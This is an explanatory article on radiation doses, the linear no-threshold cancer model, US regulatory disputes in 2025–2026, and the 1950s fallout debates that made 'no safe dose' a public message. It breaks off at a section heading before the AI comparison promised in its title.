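# The "no safe dose" message, dread risk and fear of radiation, with a comparison to worst-case claims about AI

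## Radiation doses and how their cancer risk is estimated

The "no safe dose" message is the public statement that any exposure to radiation, however small, carries risk. It grew out of the linear no-threshold model (LNT), a working assumption in radiation protection that every added dose adds some risk of cancer. Critics blame the message for much of the public's fear of radiation and for harm caused by that fear, such as deaths in needless evacuations and the early closing of reactors. Others trace the fear to the atomic bomb, to accidents, and to officials who hid the facts about them. Worst-case claims about artificial intelligence raise a similar question about how warnings affect the people who hear them. The argument about radiation depends on how large the risk from a small dose is thought to be, and estimating that risk takes a few definitions and one formula.

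### Irradiation and contamination

Ionizing radiation carries enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, gamma rays, neutrons, and alpha and beta particles, but not radio waves or visible light. ORAU, an American university consortium, explains that it harms the body by damaging molecules such as DNA. Some of it comes from unstable atoms, which release energy as they decay, and some comes from machines such as X-ray tubes, which emit radiation only while switched on.

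A person is irradiated, or exposed, when radiation reaches their body, as in a chest X-ray, which leaves no radioactive material behind. *Guidance for Radiation Accident Management*, from ORISE, a US institute that trains doctors for such accidents, states that an irradiated person is not radioactive, cannot pass anything on, and can be treated like any other patient.

Contamination is the presence of radioactive material where it isn't wanted. *Radiation Contamination Versus Exposure*, from the US public health agency CDC, distinguishes material on the skin, hair or clothes from material inside the body, which enters through the mouth, lungs or an open wound and may collect in particular organs. Contaminated people keep receiving a dose until the material decays or leaves them. According to CDC's *What Causes Contamination versus Exposure*, they can also spread it to others and should take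 steps to remove it. The amount of radioactive material is usually measured in becquerels, with one becquerel equal to one atomic decay per second. A reading in becquerels isn't enough to determine the dose, which also depends on the substance and where in the body it goes.

### The sievert

The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Its unit, the gray (Gy), is one joule per kilogram. Radiation injures tissue by breaking molecules, not by heating it. A dose of 10 Gy to the whole body within minutes can kill in a few weeks, yet the same energy per kilogram would warm water by only about two thousandths of a degree Celsius.

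Equal energies do not do equal harm, because some kinds of radiation are more damaging than others and some organs are more prone to cancer. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) therefore apply two corrections. (ICRP is an independent body of specialists, and virtually all national rules on radiation follow its advice.) The first multiplies the absorbed dose in each organ by a factor for the type of radiation. The second multiplies the result by a factor for the organ and adds up all the organs:

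effective dose = sum over organs of (organ factor × radiation factor × absorbed dose)

Effective dose is measured in sieverts (Sv) or, more often, millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. Below, "dose" means effective dose unless it is given in gray. American documents often use an older unit, the rem; 100 millirem equal 1 mSv.

An effective dose describes an imaginary reference person, averaged over both sexes and all ages. ICRP designed it for planning protection and checking that doses stay within limits, and advises against using it to estimate how an exposure affected a particular person.

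### A scale of doses

Everyone receives some radiation. The *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation* (UNSCEAR, 2024) puts the world average dose from natural sources at about 3.0 mSv a year, with averages in different places ranging from 1 to 14 mSv. About 60% of it comes from breathing in radon and thoron, radioactive gases that seep out of rock and soil. The committee's earlier figure of 2.4 mSv is still common in print. The increase reflects better data and methods, and does not necessarily mean that exposure rose.

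Medicine is the other large source in rich countries. It accounts for about 48% of the average American's yearly dose, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dose (radiation)*. The table's figures for flights and scans come from *Exposure Dose from Natural and Artificial Radiation*, by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The limits are Britain's, which follow ICRP's advice, as given in *COMARE Statement on the publication ‘Low doses of ionising radiation’* (Harrison, Hill and colleagues, 2025). They cover only doses from regulated sources, excluding natural background and medical care.

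| Exposure | Dose (mSv) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Return flight, Tokyo to New York | 0.08–0.11 | Japan's Ministry of the Environment |
| Limit for a member of the public, per year | 1 | Harrison and colleagues |
| Natural background, world average, per year | 3.0 | UNSCEAR |
| One CT scan | 2.4–12.9 | Japan's Ministry of the Environment |
| Average American, all sources, per year | 6.2 | NRC |
| Limit for a radiation worker, yearly average over five years | 20 | Harrison and colleagues |
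| Limit for a radiation worker in any one year | 50 | Harrison and colleagues |

Radiation sickness requires a dose well above any in this table. The body must receive more than about 500 mSv (0.5 gray) of penetrating radiation within minutes, which is roughly the dose from 170 years of average natural background radiation.

Scientists usually call a radiation dose "low" if it is under about 100 mSv, a cutoff related to how they interpret studies of exposed people and of cells. Harrison and colleagues accept that usage for patients and emergency workers, but for members of the public in ordinary circumstances they would reserve the word for doses below 1 mSv. When a newspaper describes a dose as "low", it could mean either limit, and one is 100 times the other.

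### Effects with a threshold, and cancer

Radiation sickness begins with nausea, fatigue, vomiting and diarrhoea, and hair loss and bleeding may follow. It occurs when radiation kills more cells than the tissue can lose and still function. This happens only above a threshold dose, and the illness gets worse as the dose rises. ICRP calls such injuries deterministic effects, or tissue reactions. Specialists do not expect them at absorbed doses under about 100 milligray. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP also judged that malformations and severe intellectual disability after exposure in the womb have a threshold.

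Cancer, by contrast, can start from damage to the DNA of a single cell, and whether it does is a matter of chance. A larger dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe. Such effects are called stochastic, meaning random. Doctors can recognise radiation burns, but they generally cannot tell whether radiation caused a tumour in someone who once received 50 mSv, because most such tumours would have appeared anyway.

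Regulators therefore treat threshold effects and cancer differently. According to the NRC's 2026 summary of the assumptions behind its current rules, keeping doses below the thresholds prevents threshold effects entirely. The agency assumes that cancer has no threshold, so its rules can only reduce the probability of cancer.

### The linear no-threshold formula

ICRP defines the LNT model as the assumption that, in the low-dose range, any dose above zero raises the risk of cancer or heritable disease in simple proportion. For cancer, as a formula:

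added lifetime risk = coefficient × dose

ICRP's coefficient for cancer is about 5.5% per sievert, or 0.0055 percentage points per millisievert. Suppose a person has a CT scan that delivers 10 mSv, which is 0.01 Sv:

5.5% per Sv × 0.01 Sv = 0.055%

So the scan adds about 0.055 percentage points, or one chance in roughly 1,800. This raises the person's lifetime risk of getting cancer from the ordinary level of around 40% to around 40.055%. A dose of 1 mSv would add a tenth as much and a dose of 100 mSv ten times as much, because the formula's graph is a straight line through zero.

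The coefficient is based largely on the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings for decades. Many of them received doses high enough for the extra cancers to be clearly detectable. To estimate the risk from small doses, ICRP halves the solid cancer risk per unit of dose, because it judges that each unit does less harm when the dose is small or received slowly.

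Other modelling choices give different estimates. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxford review*, a news report on an assessment by a team under Angela McLean, says that of 100 people who each briefly receive 100 mSv, 42 would develop cancer from other causes and one from the radiation. ICRP's coefficient gives a little over half a case for the same group, and the halving alone would explain most of the difference.

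ICRP's figure also weights cancers by severity rather than simply counting cases, and it averages over everybody, though children are generally more sensitive than adults. Britain's former Health Protection Agency (HPA) calculated separate coefficients by age, sex and type of X-ray examination, and found that they could differ from ICRP's average by up to a factor of ten. The 0.055 points in the example are therefore useful for comparing a scan with a flight or a year of background radiation, but much less useful for predicting one patient's risk.

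The same arithmetic works for doses that build up over time. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports an NRC calculation in which a dose of 1 mSv every year raises the lifetime risk of dying of cancer (which is lower than the risk of getting it) from 20% to 20.35%. At 5% per sievert, 70 years of that dose would add about the same amount.

### Why studies struggle below 100 mSv

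If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, about 4,000 of them will get cancer anyway, and the formula predicts five or six more cases. The number of cancers in a group that size varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 49 cases, so nobody could detect the extra five or six.

Larger studies can detect the risk from smaller doses, but a dose ten times smaller requires a study about a hundred times larger. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at 10 mSv, researchers would have to compare about 12 million exposed people with 12 million others and follow all of them for life. At 100 mSv they would need around 125,000 people in each group, and at 1,000 mSv about 1,250. Real studies can do somewhat better than this simple comparison, for instance by concentrating on cancers that are rare without radiation, but the number of people they need still grows in the same way as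 the dose falls.

Exposed and unexposed people also differ in how much they smoke, drink and weigh, and in how often they see a doctor. One percentage point more smokers in the exposed group could outweigh the whole predicted effect of 10 mSv, and enlarging the study with similar people would not remove this error. There is also no group with zero dose to compare against, because everyone receives some natural background radiation. Background radiation averages 1.7 mSv a year in Australia, according to ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), so over 80 years the average Australian receives about 100 mSv less than the world average. Few studies record such differences for each person.

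A study that finds nothing at 10 mSv is thus compatible with both the risk the formula predicts and no risk. Pappas points to recent large studies of nuclear workers that suggest added cancer at low doses, and the continuing dispute over the model is partly about how strong that evidence is. ICRP's *Low-dose Extrapolation of Radiation-related Cancer Risk* (2005) examined whether a universal threshold could be established, and ICRP kept the linear assumption in its 2007 recommendations.

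### Dose limits and ALARA

If risk falls in a straight line to zero, no dose limit can separate harmful doses from harmless ones, so ICRP has to decide how much risk is tolerable. In 1977 it based that judgment on the risks of death that people appeared to accept elsewhere in life. By 1990 its estimate of the risk per sievert had risen fivefold, and it cut the annual limit from 5 mSv to 1 mSv for the public and from 50 mSv to 20 mSv for workers. Harrison and colleagues remark that the reasoning behind those particular cuts is not completely clear, despite ICRP's lengthy analysis. The United States still allows most workers 50 mSv a year.

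Doses below the limit are also subject to ICRP's principle of optimisation, under which the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each person's dose should all be "as low as reasonably achievable" (the ALARA rule), with economic and social factors taken into account. A plant whose workers receive 5 mSv a year is far inside the limit, but its managers still have to consider whether thicker shielding or a shorter job near the reactor would reduce the dose at a sensible cost. The reason is the LNT model, in which each millisievert avoided reduces risk by the same small amount, whatever the starting dose. If there were a threshold, reducing doses already safely below it would have no benefit.

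How low a dose is "reasonably" achievable is a matter of judgement. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported that the NRC proposed in 2026 to drop ALARA from its rules while keeping the limits. Current ALARA objectives can be very low. For the slightly radioactive waste water that US nuclear plants release, Pappas gives the objective as no more than 0.03 mSv a year to a member of the public. By the formula, a year at that level adds less than a two-in-a-million chance of cancer.

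## What "no safe dose" says and what it leaves out

By the LNT formula even 0.03 mSv a year carries some risk, so in one sense it is not safe. Speakers use the sentence "there is no safe dose" in at least four senses:

- **Nobody has shown a threshold.** Researchers have not found a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. This is a report on the evidence.
- **Every added dose adds some probability of cancer.** This is the LNT model.
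- **No dose is acceptable.** This is a judgement about which risks are worth taking.
- **Any dose is a danger to me.** This is a prediction about one person.

The evidence has not established a threshold, meaning a dose below which radiation does no harm. In its July 2026 proposed radiation rule, the NRC found no scientific consensus on a threshold and cited a 2020 analysis concluding that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

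The failure to find a threshold does not show that none exists. Nobody could confirm a threshold at 1 mSv by counting cancers, because a study would need over a billion people in each group to detect the risk predicted at that dose. Regulators deal with this uncertainty by setting a burden of proof. When voting in 2021 to keep LNT and ALARA, one NRC commissioner wrote that the agency should not weaken its limits without convincing evidence that low doses are harmless. That is a reason to act as if every dose adds risk, but it does not show that every dose does. The NRC now says the statement that even the lowest dose raises the risk is technically consistent with LNT but too simple, because the margin of error at low doses includes no effect.

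"Every dose adds some risk" implies "no dose is acceptable" only if no benefit could justify any added risk of cancer. LNT doesn't include that assumption. ICRP assumes a linear risk and still allows exposures that do more good than harm, a test it calls justification.

Getting from "no safe dose" to "any dose is a danger to me" requires knowing the size of the risk, because people usually call something a danger when the risk is big enough to act on. The formula gives a risk of less than two in a million for 0.03 mSv and 5.5% for 1,000 mSv, and "no safe dose" applies equally to both. Even for a young child, whose risk could be several times the average, 0.03 mSv would add very little.

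### Background radiation and a chest scan

Natural background radiation is present everywhere on Earth, so if no dose were acceptable, nowhere would be an acceptable place to live. The world average is 3.0 mSv a year, and by the formula each year at that level adds about one chance in 6,000 of cancer. Over 80 years this adds about 1.3 percentage points, out of an ordinary lifetime risk of around 40%.

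Natural doses can't be assumed harmless, and neither can smaller ones. ICRP considers the cancer risk from radon confirmed by studies of people. It advises governments to set a reference level for radon in homes of no more than 10 mSv a year, and to keep reducing doses below that level where reasonable. A dose from a power plant also adds to the background dose, so knowing that it is smaller than background is little help in judging whether it does harm.

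A CT scan of the chest delivers about 6.6 mSv, according to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026). By the formula, that adds about a 1 in 2,750 chance of cancer. Of 2,750 people scanned, about 1,100 would get cancer anyway and one more would get it from the scan. For a patient whose doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, leaving a clot undiagnosed is a much greater risk. For a healthy person with no medical reason to have the scan, it adds the same risk with no benefit. Only the first scan is acceptable, though both add the same risk, so risk alone can't determine whether a scan is acceptable.

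A cruder version of the message leaves out probability. In an interview for *DOE kills decades-old radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026), radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey objected to telling people that any little bit of radiation "is going to give you a cancer". Caffrey called this fundamentally untrue, and it is untrue under the LNT model.

### Adding small doses over millions of people

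A tiny risk to each person can look large when multiplied by a whole population. The usual tool for this is the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses in person-sieverts. Suppose 10 million people each receive 0.1 mSv, about the dose from a return flight between Tokyo and New York:

10,000,000 people × 0.0001 Sv = 1,000 person-Sv

1,000 person-Sv × 5.5% per Sv = 55 calculated deaths

(With the coefficient for deaths alone, about 5%, the answer would be 50.)

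Each person's added risk is 5.5 in a million. About 2 million of the 10 million people will die of cancer anyway, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 1,300, so no study could detect the 55 deaths or rule them out. The total also doesn't show how the dose is spread. If 10,000 people each received 100 mSv, the collective dose would still be 1,000 person-sieverts and the estimate would still be 55 deaths, but each person's risk would be a thousand times higher and the evidence for it would be much better.

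UNSCEAR advises against using such sums to estimate health effects when the added doses are at or below natural background levels. World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice* reports that this is because the uncertainties at low doses are too great. Multiplying by 10 million people does not reduce them. If the true risk at 0.1 mSv is zero, the true total is zero, and if it is twice the formula's, the total is 110. Reporting only "55 deaths" leaves out that range. ICRP likewise calls collective dose inappropriate for projecting risk, and says to avoid calculating cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. It reserves collective dose for comparing technologies and protective measures, mostly for workers.

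Defenders of the sums accuse ICRP of inconsistency. The American campaign group NIRS (Nuclear Information and Resource Service) complained that ICRP says it is too uncertain to estimate cancers in a large population, but is certain enough to recommend exempting some doses from regulation. Arithmetic also supports the defenders. If each of 10 million people really does run an added risk of 5.5 in a million, the expected number of cases is 55, whether or not anyone adds up the risks. This seems right as far as it goes, and the sum is a fair statement of what LNT implies. But it is a poor measure of how many people have died, which is how readers will take it when they see it in a headline.

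Regulators still use the same multiplication to decide which protective measures are worth their cost. The NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem avoided, or $520,000 per person-sievert, as an example of a reasonable cost. At that rate, avoiding all 1,000 person-sieverts would be worth up to $520 million, or about $9.5 million per calculated death. Under the 2026 proposal, however, a company could manage public doses acceptably without analysing projected doses below 0.25 mSv a year, so it could leave the 0.1 mSv in this example out of the calculation.

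### The evidence from nuclear workers

The strongest direct evidence on low doses comes from workers exposed gradually over their careers. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) presents results from INWORKS, a study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. ARPANSA's *Low dose exposure to ionising radiation and cancer risk* reports that the workers' death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of cumulative dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. If the increase is proportional to dose, 100 milligray would raise the rate by about 5%. Since about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, that would add roughly one percentage point to the risk of dying from one, about twice the increase that ICRP's coefficient gives.

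Part of the difference arises because ICRP halves the risk for small or slow doses, a reduction that INWORKS did not support. BMJ Group's *Findings should inform rules on workplace protection from low-dose radiation, say researchers* (2023) reports no evidence that slow exposure was less harmful per unit of dose for solid cancers. To check whether smoking or asbestos could explain the result, the researchers left out deaths from lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lung, which did not change it substantially.

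A British study, *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure* (Haylock, Gillies and colleagues, 2018), also found that cancer deaths rose with dose, but its estimate of the increase was smaller. It followed 167,003 radiation workers for an average of 32 years. Deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose by 28% per sievert (90% interval 6% to 53%), and the trend remained significant without the data on cumulative doses above 100 mSv. INWORKS draws its British workers from the same registry, so the two findings are not independent. The Million Person Study of American workers and veterans is separate and still under way. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), results so far from that study and INWORKS support a linear relationship between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

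Critics of LNT have their strongest case at doses much smaller than those in studies of workers. The workers' doses added up to tens of millisieverts (mSv) over years, while the collective-dose example concerned 0.1 mSv. Estimating the risk at that dose requires extending the line below all the data. Cells repair damaged DNA, and some respond to a small dose by becoming more resistant to a later one. The NRC accepts that such mechanisms complicate a straight-line extrapolation. The World Nuclear Association, which represents more than 280 companies, argues that the evidence is clear only above about 100 mSv, limited and inconsistent below that, and absent below 1 mSv.

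None of this demonstrates a threshold. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if DNA repair were completely effective at low doses, or if a single particle's track through a cell could not cause harm. They thought both unlikely. The evidence is weaker still for hormesis, the theory that low doses are good for people. Petitioners cited it in 2015 when they asked the NRC to double the yearly limit for workers to 100 mSv, raise the public's limit to match, and end the lower limits for children and pregnant women. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence.

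### The American dispute, 2025–2026

President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that the order described the models as lacking a sound scientific basis and producing irrational results, such as protection against doses below natural levels. If LNT is right, it is rational to count such doses, even though protecting people from them may be a waste of money.

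The Energy Department, which applies its own rules to its laboratories and former weapons sites, acted before the NRC. Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo to end the department's use of ALARA on 9 January 2026, according to Camacho's *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (2026). It is less clear whether and when the department then stopped using it. A week later a spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that the department had not removed or modified its ALARA standards (*DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*). In May the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) still listed 10 CFR part 835, the department's regulation on protecting workers from radiation, among its nuclear safety requirements. By July McDermott reported that the department had stopped using ALARA. Zhang dates the change to 2025, but the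 January 2026 date for the decision is better documented.

The NRC published its own proposal on 15 July 2026. It kept LNT as the best available model and rejected a fixed safe dose as unsupported by the science. It proposed to delete ALARA, arguing that inspectors and companies had come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "possible", with no sensible stopping point. Caffrey gave Camacho an example from California, where the owner of a closed facility may have to reduce the dose to zero. That treats every dose as unacceptable, which ALARA never required.

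The proposal would replace ALARA with fixed steps. The table converts the figures in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) to millisieverts.

| Rule | Current | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Worker limit, per year | 50 mSv | 50 mSv, or up to 100 mSv if the five-year total stays within 250 mSv |
| Public limit, per year | 1 mSv, or up to 5 mSv with NRC approval | 1 mSv, or more with NRC approval and no fixed cap |
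| Constraint on radioactive emissions, per year | 0.1 mSv | 0.25 mSv |
| Below the worker limit | ALARA | Training above 1 mSv a year, individual monitoring above 5 mSv, and further measures if they justify their cost |

The NRC used LNT to calculate that the looser emissions constraint would, over 70 years, raise the added risk of fatal cancer from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people exposed at that level. The whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist quoted by Nuclear News, called the savings "quite small". He pointed out that the present emissions limits are so low that companies can easily rebut claims that their plants cause measurable harm to the public, and that higher doses could make this harder.

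The NRC (2026) said in its press release that its dose limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. This is hard to reconcile with the text of the proposal, which cites the conclusion that any threshold for cancer would be at most 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The limits are well below the doses that cause radiation sickness, but for cancer, the NRC could defend them as keeping the risk tolerable, as it did when it adopted them in 1991.

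The public could comment until 31 August. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff, called the changes "deeply flawed" in its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) and asked the NRC to redo or abandon them. By early December 2026 the NRC had not issued a final rule.

### Who still says "no safe level"

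The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an American advocacy group, states without qualification in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that "there is no safe level of exposure to radiation." Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, credited the NRC with reaffirming a scientific consensus on this point. The NRC had reaffirmed LNT only as a basis for regulation, and it objected to the inference that the lowest dose must raise the risk. UCS has a stronger argument when it says that an agency that keeps LNT has little scientific reason to stop reducing doses once they are below the limits. The remaining reason to stop is cost, and the phrase "no safe level" doesn't help an agency decide how much to spend.

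The World Nuclear Association argued the opposite in a November 2026 position statement, reported by World Nuclear News. It wants regulators to set a practical cut-off below which they make no further effort, and it objects to a "double standard" between natural and industrial doses. It points out that two return flights across the Atlantic give a passenger about as much radiation as the average nuclear power station worker receives in a year. The comparison of doses is fair, but the passenger chose to fly and benefits from the flight, whereas someone living near a plant may not have chosen the exposure or benefit from it.

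Yet the association, like UCS, accepts LNT as the best current basis for protection. Its cut-off requires only agreement that below some dose the calculated risk is too small to be worth the cost of reducing it, not proof of a threshold. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about which doses are acceptable and who should have to show that they are.

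## How bomb-test fallout made "no safe dose" a public message

The claim that no dose of radiation is safe came from experiments on fruit flies, and it first concerned heredity, and only later cancer. In 1926 and 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller gave flies high doses of X-rays and found mutations in their offspring. The work won him a Nobel Prize in 1946, and in his prize lecture, quoted in Undark's *Of Science, Fear, and Nuclear Radiation*, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose".

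Muller relied partly on an experiment by his student Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri (Raman and Jha 2026, *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*). Ray-Chaudhuri gave flies total doses as low as 400 roentgens, at rates as low as 0.01 roentgens a minute. (One roentgen, the usual unit at the time, is about 10 mSv when given to the whole body.) At that rate, 400 roentgens takes four weeks to deliver, yet the number of mutations depended only on the total dose. This was good evidence that slow delivery did not protect flies, but weak evidence about small doses, since 400 roentgens all at once would kill about half of untreated people. Later fly experiments found a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations down to 25 roentgens, which is still about 80 years of natural background radiation.

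After Hiroshima, people worried about what radiation would do to future children. *William Jackson Schull and mutation studies on human cohorts* quotes the geneticist Jack Schull, who studied the survivors' families, as recalling that the nature of the harm disturbed the public, not its straight-line relation to dose.

### Castle Bravo and the official reassurances

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its radioactive debris, called fallout, fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness. The radio operator died that September, and the survivors later faced prejudice in Japan.

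Japanese officials tried to reassure shoppers by checking tuna against the strictest standard available. But according to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, this led inspectors to find more contaminated fish, and the panic spread across the country. American and Japanese officials then turned to their scientists, who introduced the idea of a "permissible dose" to calm people.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both developing nuclear weapons and protecting the public from them. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced that radiation from the tests was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way" to people. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003), a history that draws on interviews with Lewis, recounts how this angered Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In a speech in June 1954,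 Sturtevant replied that mutations increase in direct proportion to dose, almost certainly with no threshold. He allowed that the tests might be worth the risk, but objected to Strauss's denial that there was any.

The AEC's position depended on there being a threshold below which radiation was safe. It treated 3.9 roentgens a year, nearly 40 times today's limit for the public, as safe for people near its Nevada test site. It also kept Muller out of the American delegation to a 1955 conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, saying that his paper mentioned Hiroshima. Muller sat silently in the audience during the genetics session, and the other scientists gave him a standing ovation.

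### The 1956 Academy report

As the argument grew, committees of scientists in the United States and Britain each reviewed the dangers. The US National Academy of Sciences published its study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, on 13 June 1956. Its genetics panel, which included Muller and Sturtevant, concluded that any dose, however small, can cause some mutations, and that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful. The panel recommended that the average person receive no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by age 30. But it warned against treating 10 roentgens, or any other amount, as genetically harmless, "for there is no such figure other than zero."

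The panel was writing about harm to descendants. It said that eliminating all risk was impossible and that society had to balance one risk against another, and it did not conclude that every exposure was unacceptable. It estimated that 30 years of bomb tests at the recent rate would give the average American about 0.1 roentgens, though the true figure could be from 0.02 to 0.5. Over the same period, people would receive 4.3 roentgens from natural sources and about 3 from medical X-rays. Bentley Glass, a member of the panel, later called the genetic effects of the tests "insignificant" and said he was worried about X-rays, according to The Press' *Fear Of New Atom Radiation Hazard* (1957).

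The panel also estimated that if everyone received an extra 10 roentgens, about 50,000 more children with inherited defects would be born among the next 100 million, beyond the roughly 2 million from natural causes. At the same rate, 0.1 roentgens from fallout would add about 500.

Journalists presented the findings as both alarming and reassuring. The *New York Times* put the report on its front page, with a headline calling radiation a peril to the future of man. *Time* magazine reported that the scientists were "not much worried" about weapons tests. The National Academy of Sciences (1956) had itself encouraged the more alarming reading. Its press release opened with a sentence warning that radiation from any source, even the natural environment, "is harmful to life", with no mention of heredity.

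The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) wrote to President Eisenhower the same day to complain of "misleading headlines" in the *Washington Post*. It reassured him that fallout added between 1/300 and 1/14 as much radiation as Americans already received from nature and X-rays, which roughly matches the panel's figures. The AEC quoted the panel's statement that the fallout dose was small but omitted the statement just before it, that the dose was genetically undesirable.

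The British committee reported the same month. Higuchi finds that the two reviews were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout that behaves like calcium and collects in bone, where it may cause cancer. Campaigners in both countries used the disagreement to demand that governments suspend the tests as a precaution.

### Edward Lewis and leukaemia

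Neither review covered cancer in much detail. In a May 1957 paper in *Science*, Edward Lewis, another Caltech fly geneticist, compared four groups of people who had received radiation: atomic bomb survivors, patients treated for arthritis of the spine, infants treated for an enlarged thymus gland, and American radiologists. In each group he estimated about two extra cases of leukaemia a year per million people for each roentgen or so of dose. The groups had received very different doses, so the similar rates suggested that risk rose in a straight line with dose. Lewis reasoned that if leukaemia starts with a mutation in a body cell, and mutations have no threshold, then leukaemia may not have one either.

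With this step, "no safe dose" became a warning about living people as well as their descendants. Lewis had only one small set of data below 100 roentgens, and he told Congress that assuming a straight line there was "the only prudent course". Graham DuShane, the editor of *Science*, went further, writing that anyone could now calculate, "within narrow limits", the leukaemia deaths from any increase in fallout. George Beadle, the head of Lewis's department, thought the data fitted a threshold equally well.

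Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held eight days of hearings on fallout that May and June. Shields Warren, a former head of biology and medicine at the AEC, testified that a straight-line relation between dose and leukaemia was improbable and that policy should follow the most probable case. Warren had sat on the 1956 genetics panel, so a scientist could accept that mutations had no threshold and still doubt that leukaemia had none. The biophysicist Ernest Pollard answered that wrongly assuming no threshold would do little damage, whereas wrongly assuming a threshold would hurt people. Pollard's argument works when caution does little harm, but the AEC's supporters believed that stopping the tests would weaken the country's defence against the Soviet Union.

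The committee's summary called the existence of a threshold for cancer and similar effects "the great unknown", but newspapers and magazines presented the danger with more certainty. Caron quotes a *Washington Post* headline, "All Radiation Held Perilous", and a caption in *Life* saying that Lewis had "proved" a direct relationship between radiation and leukaemia. A.W. Kimball, a statistician at the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, objected in 1958 that the data were too limited to support either a straight-line relationship or a threshold. He conceded that Lewis had never claimed to rule out a threshold.

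Polls from these years show growing concern about fallout. In 1955 fewer than one in five Americans could explain to Gallup's interviewers what fallout was, and by 1957 about half considered it a real danger. The questions differed, and so much happened between the polls that the figures cannot isolate the effect of the scientists' warnings.

### Pauling, Teller and two ways of counting

The chemist Linus Pauling, also at Caltech, used Lewis's estimate to campaign against nuclear tests. In May 1957 he launched a petition stating that "each added amount of radiation causes damage" to people's health all over the world. More than 11,000 scientists from 49 countries signed it. The petition brought the no-safe-dose message to the public without mentioning probability or how large the damage might be.

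When an audience member in Chicago asked Pauling how important fallout was, he said that its effect was relatively small, and added that one planned British bomb would cause 1,000 deaths from leukaemia. In his 1958 book *No More War!* he calculated that continued testing would cause 8,000 leukaemia deaths a year worldwide.

The AEC had by then stopped claiming that fallout was harmless. Its commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, wrote in April 1957 that no scientist denied there was a risk, but that it was extremely small compared with the risks of ordinary life. He pointed out that living in certain brick houses exposed people to far more radiation than fallout did. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television in February 1958. In a book that year, Teller and his colleague Albert Latter compared the danger from fallout to being an ounce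 overweight.

The table gives three of these estimates, each as a total and as a risk per person. The first row uses scaled-down figures from the genetics panel, and Caron reports the totals in the other two. Each risk per person is the total divided by the number of births or people.

| Estimate | As a total | As a risk to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics panel: 30 years of fallout in the US | About 500 children with inherited defects among the next 100 million births | 1 in 200,000 per birth |
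| Lewis: continued fallout in the US | About 10 leukaemia deaths a year | 1 in 17 million a year |
| Pauling: continued fallout worldwide | 8,000 leukaemia deaths a year | 1 in 360,000 a year |

Lewis told Congress that the deaths would be "an exceedingly minute fraction" of the population, but that each would "correspond to somebody". Pauling's risk per person is almost 50 times larger than Lewis's. Both men used the same estimate of leukaemia per unit of dose, so the difference must come mostly from the doses they assumed. Pauling counted strontium-90 in bone and spread the exposure over the whole world, though most of the fallout stayed in the northern hemisphere. Lewis thought Pauling's totals were exaggerated.

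Libby and Teller made fair comparisons of size but left out consent. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel Peace laureate, objected in 1957 that people all over the world were losing health and life for the military security of a few nations. American bomb tests didn't protect people in India, who had no vote on them. A comparison with brick houses doesn't answer that objection, which doesn't depend on the total being 8,000. Pauling's totals, though, hid how uncertain the doses and the straight line were.

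Beadle suspected that scientists' views about weapons were shaping their views about health. He wrote that those who thought more bombs would prevent a war tended to dismiss the biological risk, while those who thought the opposite were tempted to support their case with arguments that only sounded scientific.

### Milk, baby teeth and the test ban

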